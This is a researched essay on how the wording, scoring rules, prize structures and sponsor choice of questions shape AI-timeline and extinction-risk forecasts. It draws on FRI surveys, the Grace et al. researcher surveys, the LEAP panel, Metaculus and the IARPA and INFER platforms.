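The largest effect comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran alongside its 2022 persuasion tournament. The 912 participants were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. FRI recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform, and asked them for percentages, as its research director explained in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and those of its experts.

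FRI then gave the same people a list of ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time participants had to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

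The crowd hadn't changed, so the way FRI asked must account for most of the difference. But FRI switched from percentages to odds and added the examples at the same time, so it's impossible to tell how much each change contributed. The examples probably mattered a great deal, because when FRI later removed the lowest ones, several people chose the lowest that remained. Karger thought these people might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might be trying to say that the risk was very low.

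The percentage format has the opposite problem, since people may give a number that sounds small to them without meaning it literally. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. So neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million reliably measures what the public believes.

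By September 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had not tested the odds format on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), expected it to affect them less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A critic agreed but replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller could still change their forecasts a lot. Metaculus also collects percentages, so its 1% forecast of extinction within five years of AGI was collected in the format that produced higher numbers in FRI's survey. Its regular users are more practised than the public, but nobody appears to have tested how much that practice reduces the effect.

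### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. For each milestone, a researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

The version about tasks required machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the version about occupations required the same for every occupation. In both versions, researchers were supposed to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. The forecast dates were 69 years apart, though they should have been close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

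The gap appeared in more than one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported forecasts from 352 researchers, who gave an even chance of automating all occupations within 122 years and all tasks within about 45. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2164 for occupations and 2060 for tasks. The date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast by more than five times as much.

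Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Researchers who received the occupations version first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem more distant. They may also have pictured more physical work, or imagined companies replacing people despite being told not to. Only the tasks version told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The 69-year gap therefore reflects the differences between two whole sets of questions, and some of it may come from a real difference between the events researchers had in mind.

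Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and varied only the form of the answer. Half of the researchers received fixed years and gave the probability that it would happen by each one. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave a year for each. The forecast date for a 50% chance was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues had seen the same pattern in earlier surveys. They could not say which form was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

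Platforms use both forms. Metaculus's general AI question asks for a date, while many questions in its "Future of AI" series fix a year and ask for a probability. If Metaculus users react as the researchers did, a sponsor could get a later implied date for AGI by commissioning a set of yes-or-no questions about 2035, 2045 and 2075. The effect may be weaker on a platform where people can compare several forecasts on the same subject.

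The survey also tested three versions of a question about extinction. The median was 5% when researchers were asked about future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10% when the question gave humans' inability to control AI as the cause. The second outcome can't be likelier than the first, because loss of control is one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The doubling exaggerates the effect, since people tend to answer in round numbers, and the averages were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%. But the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, when different and much smaller groups answered. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the general version left its median at 5%.

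Some wording changes make no detectable difference. Grace and colleagues asked how much priority society should give to AI safety research and, for some participants, added work on biased AI systems to the list of examples. This made safety research sound more relevant to everyday problems, but the answers were statistically indistinguishable (p = .56). Showing that a loaded phrase moved a forecast therefore requires testing two versions of the question.

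### Three scenarios for 2030

A dispute in November 2025 showed how hard it is to judge a question that has only one version. FRI, which Open Philanthropy has funded, had published *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on its monthly LEAP surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write Pulitzer-worthy novels and outcompete any human software engineer. In the slow scenario, it would handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and make songs as good as a major record label's. Robots in some homes would also load the dishwasher, but more slowly than most people.

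In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the survey offered no scenario in which AI stagnated or made only modest progress. Bouchard considered even the slow scenario close to AGI, and thought that putting it at the bottom of the range could lead experts to treat that much progress as a minimum. Forecasters on Metaculus, which Bouchard regarded as optimistic about AI, did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

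Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that FRI had asked participants which scenario matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. A longer list of scenarios would have covered more possibilities but made the survey more tiring and the answers worse. Some participants had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy also pointed to other LEAP questions with a wider range of answers.

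The "best match" rule lets a sceptic forecast stagnation, but reading three accounts of impressive machines may still anchor the sceptic towards a more optimistic view. Bouchard's strongest point was that nobody can tell how large this effect was with only one version of the question. Murphy accepted that framing matters and said that LEAP was testing it. FRI does not appear to have published the results.

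Later evidence makes the slow scenario look less extreme, at least for software. By May 2026, METR had measured Anthropic's Mythos model completing tasks that take human experts about three hours, with 80% success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The slow scenario required longer tasks by the end of 2030, but with only about 50% success. Bouchard had put the chance of AI gaining the slow scenario's capabilities by then at well under 0.1%, which now looks much too low for the programming part. This doesn't settle whether the scenarios influenced experts in 2025, because an anchor can also push people towards the right answer.

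Answers to another LEAP question suggest that few experts expected stagnation. The question uses a ten-level scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. In spring 2026 experts gave a 70% chance that AI would reach at least level 8 by 2040, though they could have chosen a lower level. But the question is about effects on society ten years after the scenarios end, so the answers can't show what experts would have said about 2030 if FRI had offered a fourth scenario.

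FRI first asked the panel this question in 2025, and among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that asking the same people again may help separate real changes of mind from noise. But if a question pushes everyone in the same direction, it will probably do so every time, so repeating it is a better measure of how opinion has changed than of how people would have answered a differently worded question.

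The choice of scenarios can also limit what forecasts on other questions show. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a LEAP survey on catastrophes in which panelists made many of their forecasts under specific assumptions about AI progress. If none of the scenarios in such a survey describes stagnation, the forecasts based on them can't show how much danger people expect if AI stalls.

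### A vote share is not a probability

The same LEAP question led to a separate reporting mistake. FRI's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But FRI had asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Bouchard compared this to an election, in which a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

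The forum writer titotal worked through the consequences. To adapt titotal's figures, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is then:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Her best answer would be 36%, because FRI scored the question by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of the outcomes they expect. If FRI had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. She could therefore report 36% or 20%, depending on the scoring rule, while still believing that rapid progress has a 23% chance.

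The published figure of 23% could be misleading. An expert who gave that answer and had the same opinion of the panel would have believed that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. But 4% should not replace the published figure, because nobody knows what the experts thought of their colleagues' judgement. Many may also have misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages with its scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had.

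FRI chose the unusual design so that it could score everyone's predictions. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but FRI will be able to count the panel's votes. Karger also argued that the question separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what the expert thinks others will say. titotal accepted that some questions need to be scorable but wanted FRI to ask directly for a probability as well.

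By 2 December 2025 FRI had corrected the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. That is fair to the report as a whole, but this question was one of only a few about AI progress in general, and the figure was easy to quote. In December the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still told readers that experts saw "only a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

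FRI worded its spring 2026 question about AGI differently, asking for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI existed before 2100. The answer is a genuine probability, but of the panelists agreeing rather than of AGI itself.

### The two general AI questions on Metaculus

The milestones in Metaculus's two best-known AI questions are much more concrete than LEAP's scenarios. Each question requires a single system to pass every test.

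| Type of test | Weakly general AI (January 2020) | General AI (August 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-based Turing test of the standard needed for the Loebner Silver Prize, once offered for chatbots | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences, and a top-quarter score in SAT mathematics after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | An average of 90% on questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each |
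| Practical task | Exploring all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari |
| Programming | None | 90% of interview-level problems solved at the first attempt |

The weakly general question came from a user called Anthony, who is probably Anthony Aguirre, Metaculus's co-founder. The general question's author is harder to identify. Neither question has a known sponsor, although Open Philanthropy was already paying Metaculus for other AI forecasts when both appeared. If Aguirre did write the weakly general question, then someone with a long-standing interest in AI risk chose the definition that gives the earlier date. But the question appeared three years before his institute called for a pause in AI development, and Metaculus published the stricter definition within months. The survey results show how far a sponsor could move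 a forecast by choosing the wording, but they are not evidence that any sponsor did so here.

Each additional test makes the date later, even if every test is easy. Suppose forecasters thought AI had an 80% chance of passing each of the general question's four types of test by the end of 2030. If the tests were independent, the chance of passing all four would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. Without the Ferrari test it would be 0.8³, or 51%, and the median date would move from after the end of 2030 to just before it, even though no forecaster had changed their mind about AI. In practice the same advances help with several tests, which reduces the effect, but if the Ferrari test is much harder than the rest, removing it could make the date years earlier.

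Detailed conditions can keep a question open after AI has acquired the ability the question was meant to measure. The question on weakly general AI requires a system to do well at SAT mathematics with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Current models are far beyond SAT mathematics, but developers train them on web text that probably contains more exams than that. A developer might have to train a system specially to meet the condition, and has little commercial reason to do so. The forecast date therefore depends partly on whether anyone will bother to meet the conditions and announce the result.

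LEAP's definition of AGI, by contrast, requires no robotics. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. But a footnote to the same announcement defines AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If so, the median expert expected this in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

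In late 2026, Metaculus's forecast date for general AI was November 2030, about 19 years before the LEAP experts' date of 2050. Different definitions can't explain the whole gap, because different people made the forecasts at different times and LEAP's depends on a panel vote. LEAP's date also leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it would move the even-chance date to roughly the late 2050s.

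Both Metaculus questions were still open in the second half of 2026. Since autumn 2025, the median date for weakly general AI had moved one month earlier, to September 2027, while the median date for general AI had moved 31 months earlier. Someone who followed only the weakly general question would have concluded that expectations had barely changed in a year.

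## Does neutral scoring protect against a slanted choice of questions?

Forecasting platforms have a good answer to concerns about sponsors choosing the questions. Forecasters can improve their scores only by being right, no matter who picks the question. A sponsor who commissions twenty questions about AI catastrophe can't make anyone give a high probability, and forecasters who think the danger is exaggerated can earn points by giving low ones. If the deadlines pass without a catastrophe, the platform will have a public record of twenty events that didn't happen, which wouldn't help a sponsor who wants to cause alarm.

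### Why an honest forecast earns the best score

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who reports 80% for an event scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, if it happens and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it doesn't. The best possible score is zero, for a forecaster who gave 100% to what happened.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. Her expected score is:

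E(*q*) = *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

To find her best report, differentiate with respect to *q* and set the result to zero:

*p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = 0

This rearranges to *p*(1 − *q*) = *q*(1 − *p*), so *q* = *p*. The second derivative, −*p*/*q*² − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)², is always negative, so the honest report gives a higher expected score than any other report. The table gives an example in which she believes the event is 70% likely.

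| Report | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| 99% | −0.010 | −4.605 | −1.389 |

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If her score were the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she would expect 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, and would do best by reporting 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting your true belief always gives you the best expected score.

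The logarithmic formula doesn't depend on who wrote the question or paid for it. Metaculus's tournament scoring also keeps obvious questions from affecting the prizes. It uses the Peer score, which is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If everyone gives 99.9% to the sun rising tomorrow, everyone's Peer score is zero, so adding five such questions to a tournament leaves the prizes unchanged, according to Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring*.

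### Questions that never produce a score

The proof applies only after someone has chosen the question, so it has no bearing on why a platform asks about extinction instead of employment. It also assumes that the forecaster will receive a score and care about it, which isn't true for some of the AI questions that interest sponsors most.

If AI wipes out humanity, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so forecasters can only be scored on an extinction question if the answer is "no". That score is ln(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability they gave to extinction, and it is highest when *q* is zero. Someone who believes the risk is 5% but cares only about points should therefore enter 0.1%, the lowest probability Metaculus accepts. The platform's 1% forecast of extinction within five years of AGI depends on its users' honesty, which the scoring rule doesn't reward on this question. The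 incentive to understate the risk works against a sponsor who wants a frightening number.

Other questions may resolve too late to give forecasters much reason to do careful research now. Metaculus's general AI question can stay open until 2199, so forecasters may wait several decades for their points.

Scoring can't hold forecasters to account on questions that nobody resolves, and some questions stay unresolved after they are due. For *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, Dillon (2021) collected 259 AI questions from the platform. The person who wrote many of them told Dillon that he intended to resolve up to 40 overdue questions within a few weeks, but he hadn't done so 18 months later.

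Missing results can also make the available ones misleading. Of the 41 questions in Dillon's collection that asked for a date, only seven had resolved, and six of those events had come earlier than forecast. A question about when something will happen usually resolves only once it has happened, so the early surprises show up first and can make it look as if forecasters underestimated AI. When Dillon included the unresolved questions, he found five events that forecasters had considered at least 75% likely to have happened by then. Only two had, though a third question perhaps should have resolved as well.

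### Results of the AI Progress Tournament

The best available test of a sponsor's own list of questions is the AI Progress Tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. Prieto compared forecasts with outcomes for the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Most of these questions had resolved by the time ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, or shortly afterwards, so the results apply to an earlier period of AI.

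For each question, he looked up where the actual value fell within the crowd's forecast distribution. If an outcome was at the 90th percentile, for example, the crowd had given a 90% chance to a lower value. He reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. If the crowd had no bias, the outcomes should be spread evenly across the scale. Across all 69 questions, the spread was close enough to even that he found no evidence of bias, but the results were different when he looked at the categories separately.

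| Category | Example | Error in the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, or standard tests of AI | Best score on a test of text or images | Underestimated progress |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the best graphics chip | Overestimated progress |
| Paper counts | Number of papers in one branch of machine learning by a set date | Overestimated progress |
| Economic indicators | Stock market value of certain technology companies | Slightly overestimated, but consistent with no bias |

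The forecasts had no overall bias, which supports the platforms' defence. Open Philanthropy was worried about advanced AI, and forecasters hoping to please it might have predicted rapid progress on every question, but they didn't. However, the forecasts were unbiased overall only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and that depended on how many questions of each kind were on the list.

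Some of the questions were also poor measures of AI progress. Several questions on computing power used the TOP500 list, but Prieto pointed out that it ranks supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that some of its top machines have no graphics chips, the kind most used for AI. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on research. A forecaster could predict either figure perfectly and receive full credit without knowing much about AI's future.

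The forecasts weren't especially accurate either. Their average logarithmic score when the questions closed was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions that asked for a number or date. (These scores can exceed zero because they use the height of the forecaster's probability curve instead of a single probability.) About 70% of the tournament's forecasts scored better than a flat curve, which treats every value in the range as equally likely and scores zero.

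The comparison with the rest of the site is a little unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. But within the tournament, forecasts made further ahead did not score worse. Prieto suggested that the questions might have been harder than most, or that forecasters might have worked on them less carefully despite the prize money.

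A smaller set of AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020 gives some support to either explanation. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered these questions, and averaged 1.766 on the 11 resolved ones about numbers or dates. They showed no general tendency to expect progress too soon, though people who worry about AI might seem likely to. Only 34 of their questions had resolved, too few to break down by category.

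### How the mix of questions can reverse a verdict

The choice of questions can change a crowd's apparent bias without changing any forecast. Suppose a platform has two kinds of AI question. On benchmarks, outcomes fall on average at the 65th percentile of the crowd's forecasts, so the crowd underestimates progress. On computing power, they fall at the 35th percentile, so it overestimates progress. If benchmarks make up a share *w* of the list, the overall average is:

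65*w* + 35(1 − *w*)

An average above 50 suggests that the crowd is too cautious about AI, and an average below 50 suggests that it is too excited.

| Benchmark questions | Computing questions | Average percentile | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 56 | Underestimates progress |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | None |
| 30 | 70 | 44 | Overestimates progress |

The same forecasters could give the same answers in all three cases and receive the same score on each question. But someone adjusting Metaculus's date for general AI would move it earlier based on the 70:30 record and later based on the 30:70 record. A sponsor could unintentionally cause either result by commissioning more of the questions it found interesting.

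The even split appears unbiased here only because the two errors are the same size. If outcomes on computing power fell at the 20th percentile instead, two-thirds of the questions would need to be about benchmarks for the list to look unbiased. Publishing results by category, as Prieto did, prevents the errors from cancelling out, although someone still has to choose the categories.

The mix of questions can also affect which forecasters look trustworthy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on 38 resolved questions from its 2022 persuasion tournament. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters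 had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6% likely.

Across all the resolved questions, however, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. For example, experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. A sponsor who paid only for the AI questions would have had good reason to prefer the experts, while one who paid only for the green technology questions might have preferred the superforecasters. There are too few AI questions to establish which group forecasts better, particularly since the same advances in language models contributed to all their outcomes.

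An easy list of questions can make a whole platform look more accurate. In 2023 Metaculus reviewed its forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI using the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A critic had calculated an average of 0.237 for the community prediction and called that close to chance. Metaculus replied that this figure covered only a small subset of its AI questions and that the average for all 64 was 0.207. It added that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, will average 0.21 on questions forecast at 70%, because the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability.

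That is a fair defence, but the same formula gives 0.0475 for events that are 95% likely. Replacing uncertain questions with nearly settled ones could therefore cut a platform's average score by more than three-quarters without any gain in skill. Metaculus also warned that a good record on AI questions in general doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one.

### Did the same errors continue?

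Later results don't show a stable pattern that readers could correct for. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. The table gives the median forecast for seven of the survey's questions.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's standard) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
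| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but the companies' revenue was nearly double the forecast. In the earlier tournament, forecasters had underestimated benchmarks and slightly overestimated economic indicators. Anyone who lowered their economic forecasts because of that result would have done even worse on revenue. The comparison is loose, because a company's sales differ from the share prices in the earlier tournament, and the survey attracted a different group of people. Its organisers recruited mainly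 through X and a newsletter, and half of the participants expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

Epoch AI says the survey tracks a worldview like that of *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research and serious dangers follow. About half of the questions were therefore about benchmarks related to AI research, which the crowd predicted well. The crowd did worse on questions about AI's effects on the wider world, so the same people would have looked like poorer forecasters if every question had been about those effects.

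The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from AI persuasion. The median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its risk framework in April 2025, so the question could not be scored.

Some forecasts for 2026 also became outdated quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions its author made in mid-January, including one about the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time. By early March, the author already considered that prediction clearly too conservative.

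### When prizes reward exaggeration

Reporting honest probabilities gives a forecaster the highest expected score, but a forecaster who wants to win a prize may do better by taking risks. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 other players, using Metaculus's scoring rule at the time. One player, who knew the true probabilities, finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting them honestly. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

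A distorted forecast lowers a player's average score but makes very high and very low scores more likely. If only the top three win money, finishing last pays the same as finishing fourth, so the extra low scores don't reduce the player's winnings. The incentive to distort one answer became much weaker after about ten questions, because good luck on one question counts for less in a long tournament.

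Metaculus now concentrates prizes less heavily than it used to. According to Sylvain, Metaculus compared scoring methods on its past tournaments and found that the old system gave the best forecaster an average of 41% of the prize money. The current system, which is based on the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, would have given 21%.

Squaring still gives some reward for risk. A forecaster certain to total 100 points has a squared total of 10,000. One with an equal chance of 0 or 200 also averages 100 points, but her squared total is either 0 or 40,000, which averages 20,000. If other forecasters' scores stay the same, she can expect nearly twice the prize. Over many independent questions, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and totals as uncertain as hers become rare. Metaculus therefore describes the method as "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent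 questions.

A sponsor could therefore affect the answers by commissioning a short list of questions with a large prize. A longer list on a single subject might not prevent this, because one unexpectedly good AI model could raise the results on every benchmark. Forty related questions may protect little better than a handful of unrelated ones. Metaculus can give closely related questions less weight, which helps if its staff notice the connection in time.

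Prizes also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know, because a useful comment helps their rivals for the money. This may help explain the thin discussion in the AI Progress Tournament. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better not to share. A sponsor who offers larger prizes may therefore see fewer of the reasons behind the forecasts.

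### Events that can happen early

Some scoring rules have favoured high forecasts for events that could happen at any time. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two other forecasting platforms. Both averaged a forecaster's errors only over the days a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the forecaster's whole record, but if it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. Her best opening forecast is therefore:

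0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%

Metaculus avoids this by counting the days between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zeros. But it still awards the points soon after the event happens, so an impatient forecaster has a reason to bet on an early "yes". Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, worked out the effect. Let *p* be the forecaster's real probability for the event, *e* the chance that it happens early, and *r* the extra value she puts on an early reward. Her best report is:

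(*p* + *er*) / (1 + *er*)

If she thinks an event is 40% likely, with a 30% chance of happening early, and values an early reward 50% more than a late one, she should report 0.55/1.15, or about 48%. If she doesn't care when the reward comes, *r* is zero and she should report 40%.

Impatience affects forecasts of dates too. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, so her true median is ten years away. Under Hoga and Lehmann's model, if she discounts future rewards by 5% a year, she would do best to report a median of about 7.6 years.

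To see whether real forecasters behave this way, they sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus by hand. Of the events in these questions, 775 had a scheduled date, such as elections, and 798 could happen early but could not be ruled out early. They then compared each of 202 active forecasters' records on the two kinds, adjusting for differences in subject. For events that happened 70% of the time, the forecasters gave about 70% if the date was fixed and 79% if the event could come early. For events that happened 30% of the time, the figures were about 33% and 36%.

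Forecasters might misjudge sudden events for reasons unrelated to scoring. Hoga and Lehmann doubt this because forecasts were too low on a smaller group of questions that could resolve early only as "no", and impatience would explain both errors. The effect on long-range AI forecasts is less certain, since only 2% to 3% of the predictions were about AI and half of them covered less than four months. Hoga and Lehmann expect larger distortions over longer periods, but most of the questions that could test this haven't resolved.

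Dillon's older results fit the pattern. He examined 41 yes-or-no questions on whether some AI development would occur by a certain date, the type most exposed to impatience. The community's forecasts implied that about 17 would resolve "yes", but only 11 did. If the forecasts were accurate and the questions independent, a result that low would have about a 2.5% chance. But AI developments tend to come together, so luck is a likelier explanation than it would be for independent questions.

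A question's format can therefore change the answers even when the scoring rule is unchanged. A sponsor who always asked whether AI would do something before a deadline would probably get probabilities slightly higher than the forecasters believed. This bias comes from when the reward arrives, so it is separate from a framing effect. Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and to withhold all rewards until then. That would work well for next year's benchmark scores, but for the arrival of general AI, forecasters proved right in 2030 might wait until 2050 for their points.

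## How do other platforms decide which AI questions to ask?

Metaculus's users, staff and partners all help choose its questions. Other platforms have left the choice to intelligence officials, policy researchers, traders or software. Open Philanthropy has funded several of these arrangements, so we can compare how the AI questions vary with who chooses them when the funder is the same.

### Questions for an intelligence agency

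The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2011 to 2015 it supported five university teams in four tournaments on world events, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, was so much more accurate than its rivals that IARPA funded only that team from the third year on.

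The agency's needs determined the subjects of the questions. In the 2014–15 season, the project grouped most of its questions under nine policy concerns, including whether Iran would become more cooperative and whether Europe would integrate further. Forecasters predicted when Iran's government would release the journalist Jason Rezaian, for example, and whether Scotland would vote for independence. None of the concerns was about AI, which was a much less prominent political issue at the time.

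A sponsor that sets the questions can make a contest fairer. IARPA wanted to know which team had the best methods, and a common set of questions allowed it to compare the teams. If the teams had written their own questions, they could have chosen easy ones.

IARPA's choice of questions also reached forecasters on Metaculus, which the agency had never funded. In *Questions from the IARPA forecasting competition* (2018), Metaculus told users that it had imported questions from a later IARPA contest. A sponsor's questions can spread this way simply because good questions take work to write.

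IARPA gave up more control over the questions with SciCast, a science and technology forecasting site that George Mason University launched in January 2014. IARPA chose the field, but experts had a say in which events within it were worth forecasting. IARPA's *ForeST* describes the programme behind the site, which tested ways of finding questions in scientific papers and patents, and looked for ways to have more than 10,000 scientists and engineers help write and resolve them.

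But SciCast depended on IARPA's money, and it closed in June 2015 after losing its main funding. Its organisers hoped to reopen that autumn with another large sponsor, but they hadn't by January 2016.

### One funder, two kinds of AI question

Open Philanthropy also paid for a platform that took its questions from the US government. The platform grew out of Foretell, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) founded in early 2020.

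CSET's staff first wrote scenarios of the future and then derived questions from them. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025 that combine rising or falling tension between the United States and China with a growing or shrinking AI industry. After consulting experts, CSET left out the fourth combination, in which both tension and the industry declined, because it considered this unlikely.

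The staff then listed trends that would lead to each scenario and figures that would measure each trend. Their figures on AI included Pentagon research contracts, job advertisements in machine learning and visas for workers at large technology companies. None was about machines matching human intelligence or escaping human control.

Foretell's staff could also influence the conclusions through the way they combined the answers. For each figure, they projected the past trend forward and compared the projection with the crowd's forecast:

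trend departure = gap between forecast and projection / width of the projection's 95% range

For example, the crowd expected trade between the two countries to total $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the range, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9. Three other signs of tension had departures of 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and the average of all four was 0.6. Page and colleagues point out that the result would rise to 0.8 if trade had half the weight and the last sign, Chinese flights into Japanese airspace, had only a tenth. The crowd would then appear to expect more tension even though nobody had changed a forecast.

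They also warn that forecasters might distort their answers to promote a policy. They don't discuss whether staff might do the same through their choice of scenarios, but they published their data and model so that others could try different choices.

In September 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded a University of Maryland laboratory $7,993,780 over two years for two forecasting platforms, according to Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*. The award came eight months before the first platform grant to Metaculus and was nearly $2.5 million larger. Russell (2022), the laboratory's chief scientist, told Foretell's users in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that their site had joined a programme called INFER and that US policymakers would define its questions. The first subjects included American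 competitiveness in AI.

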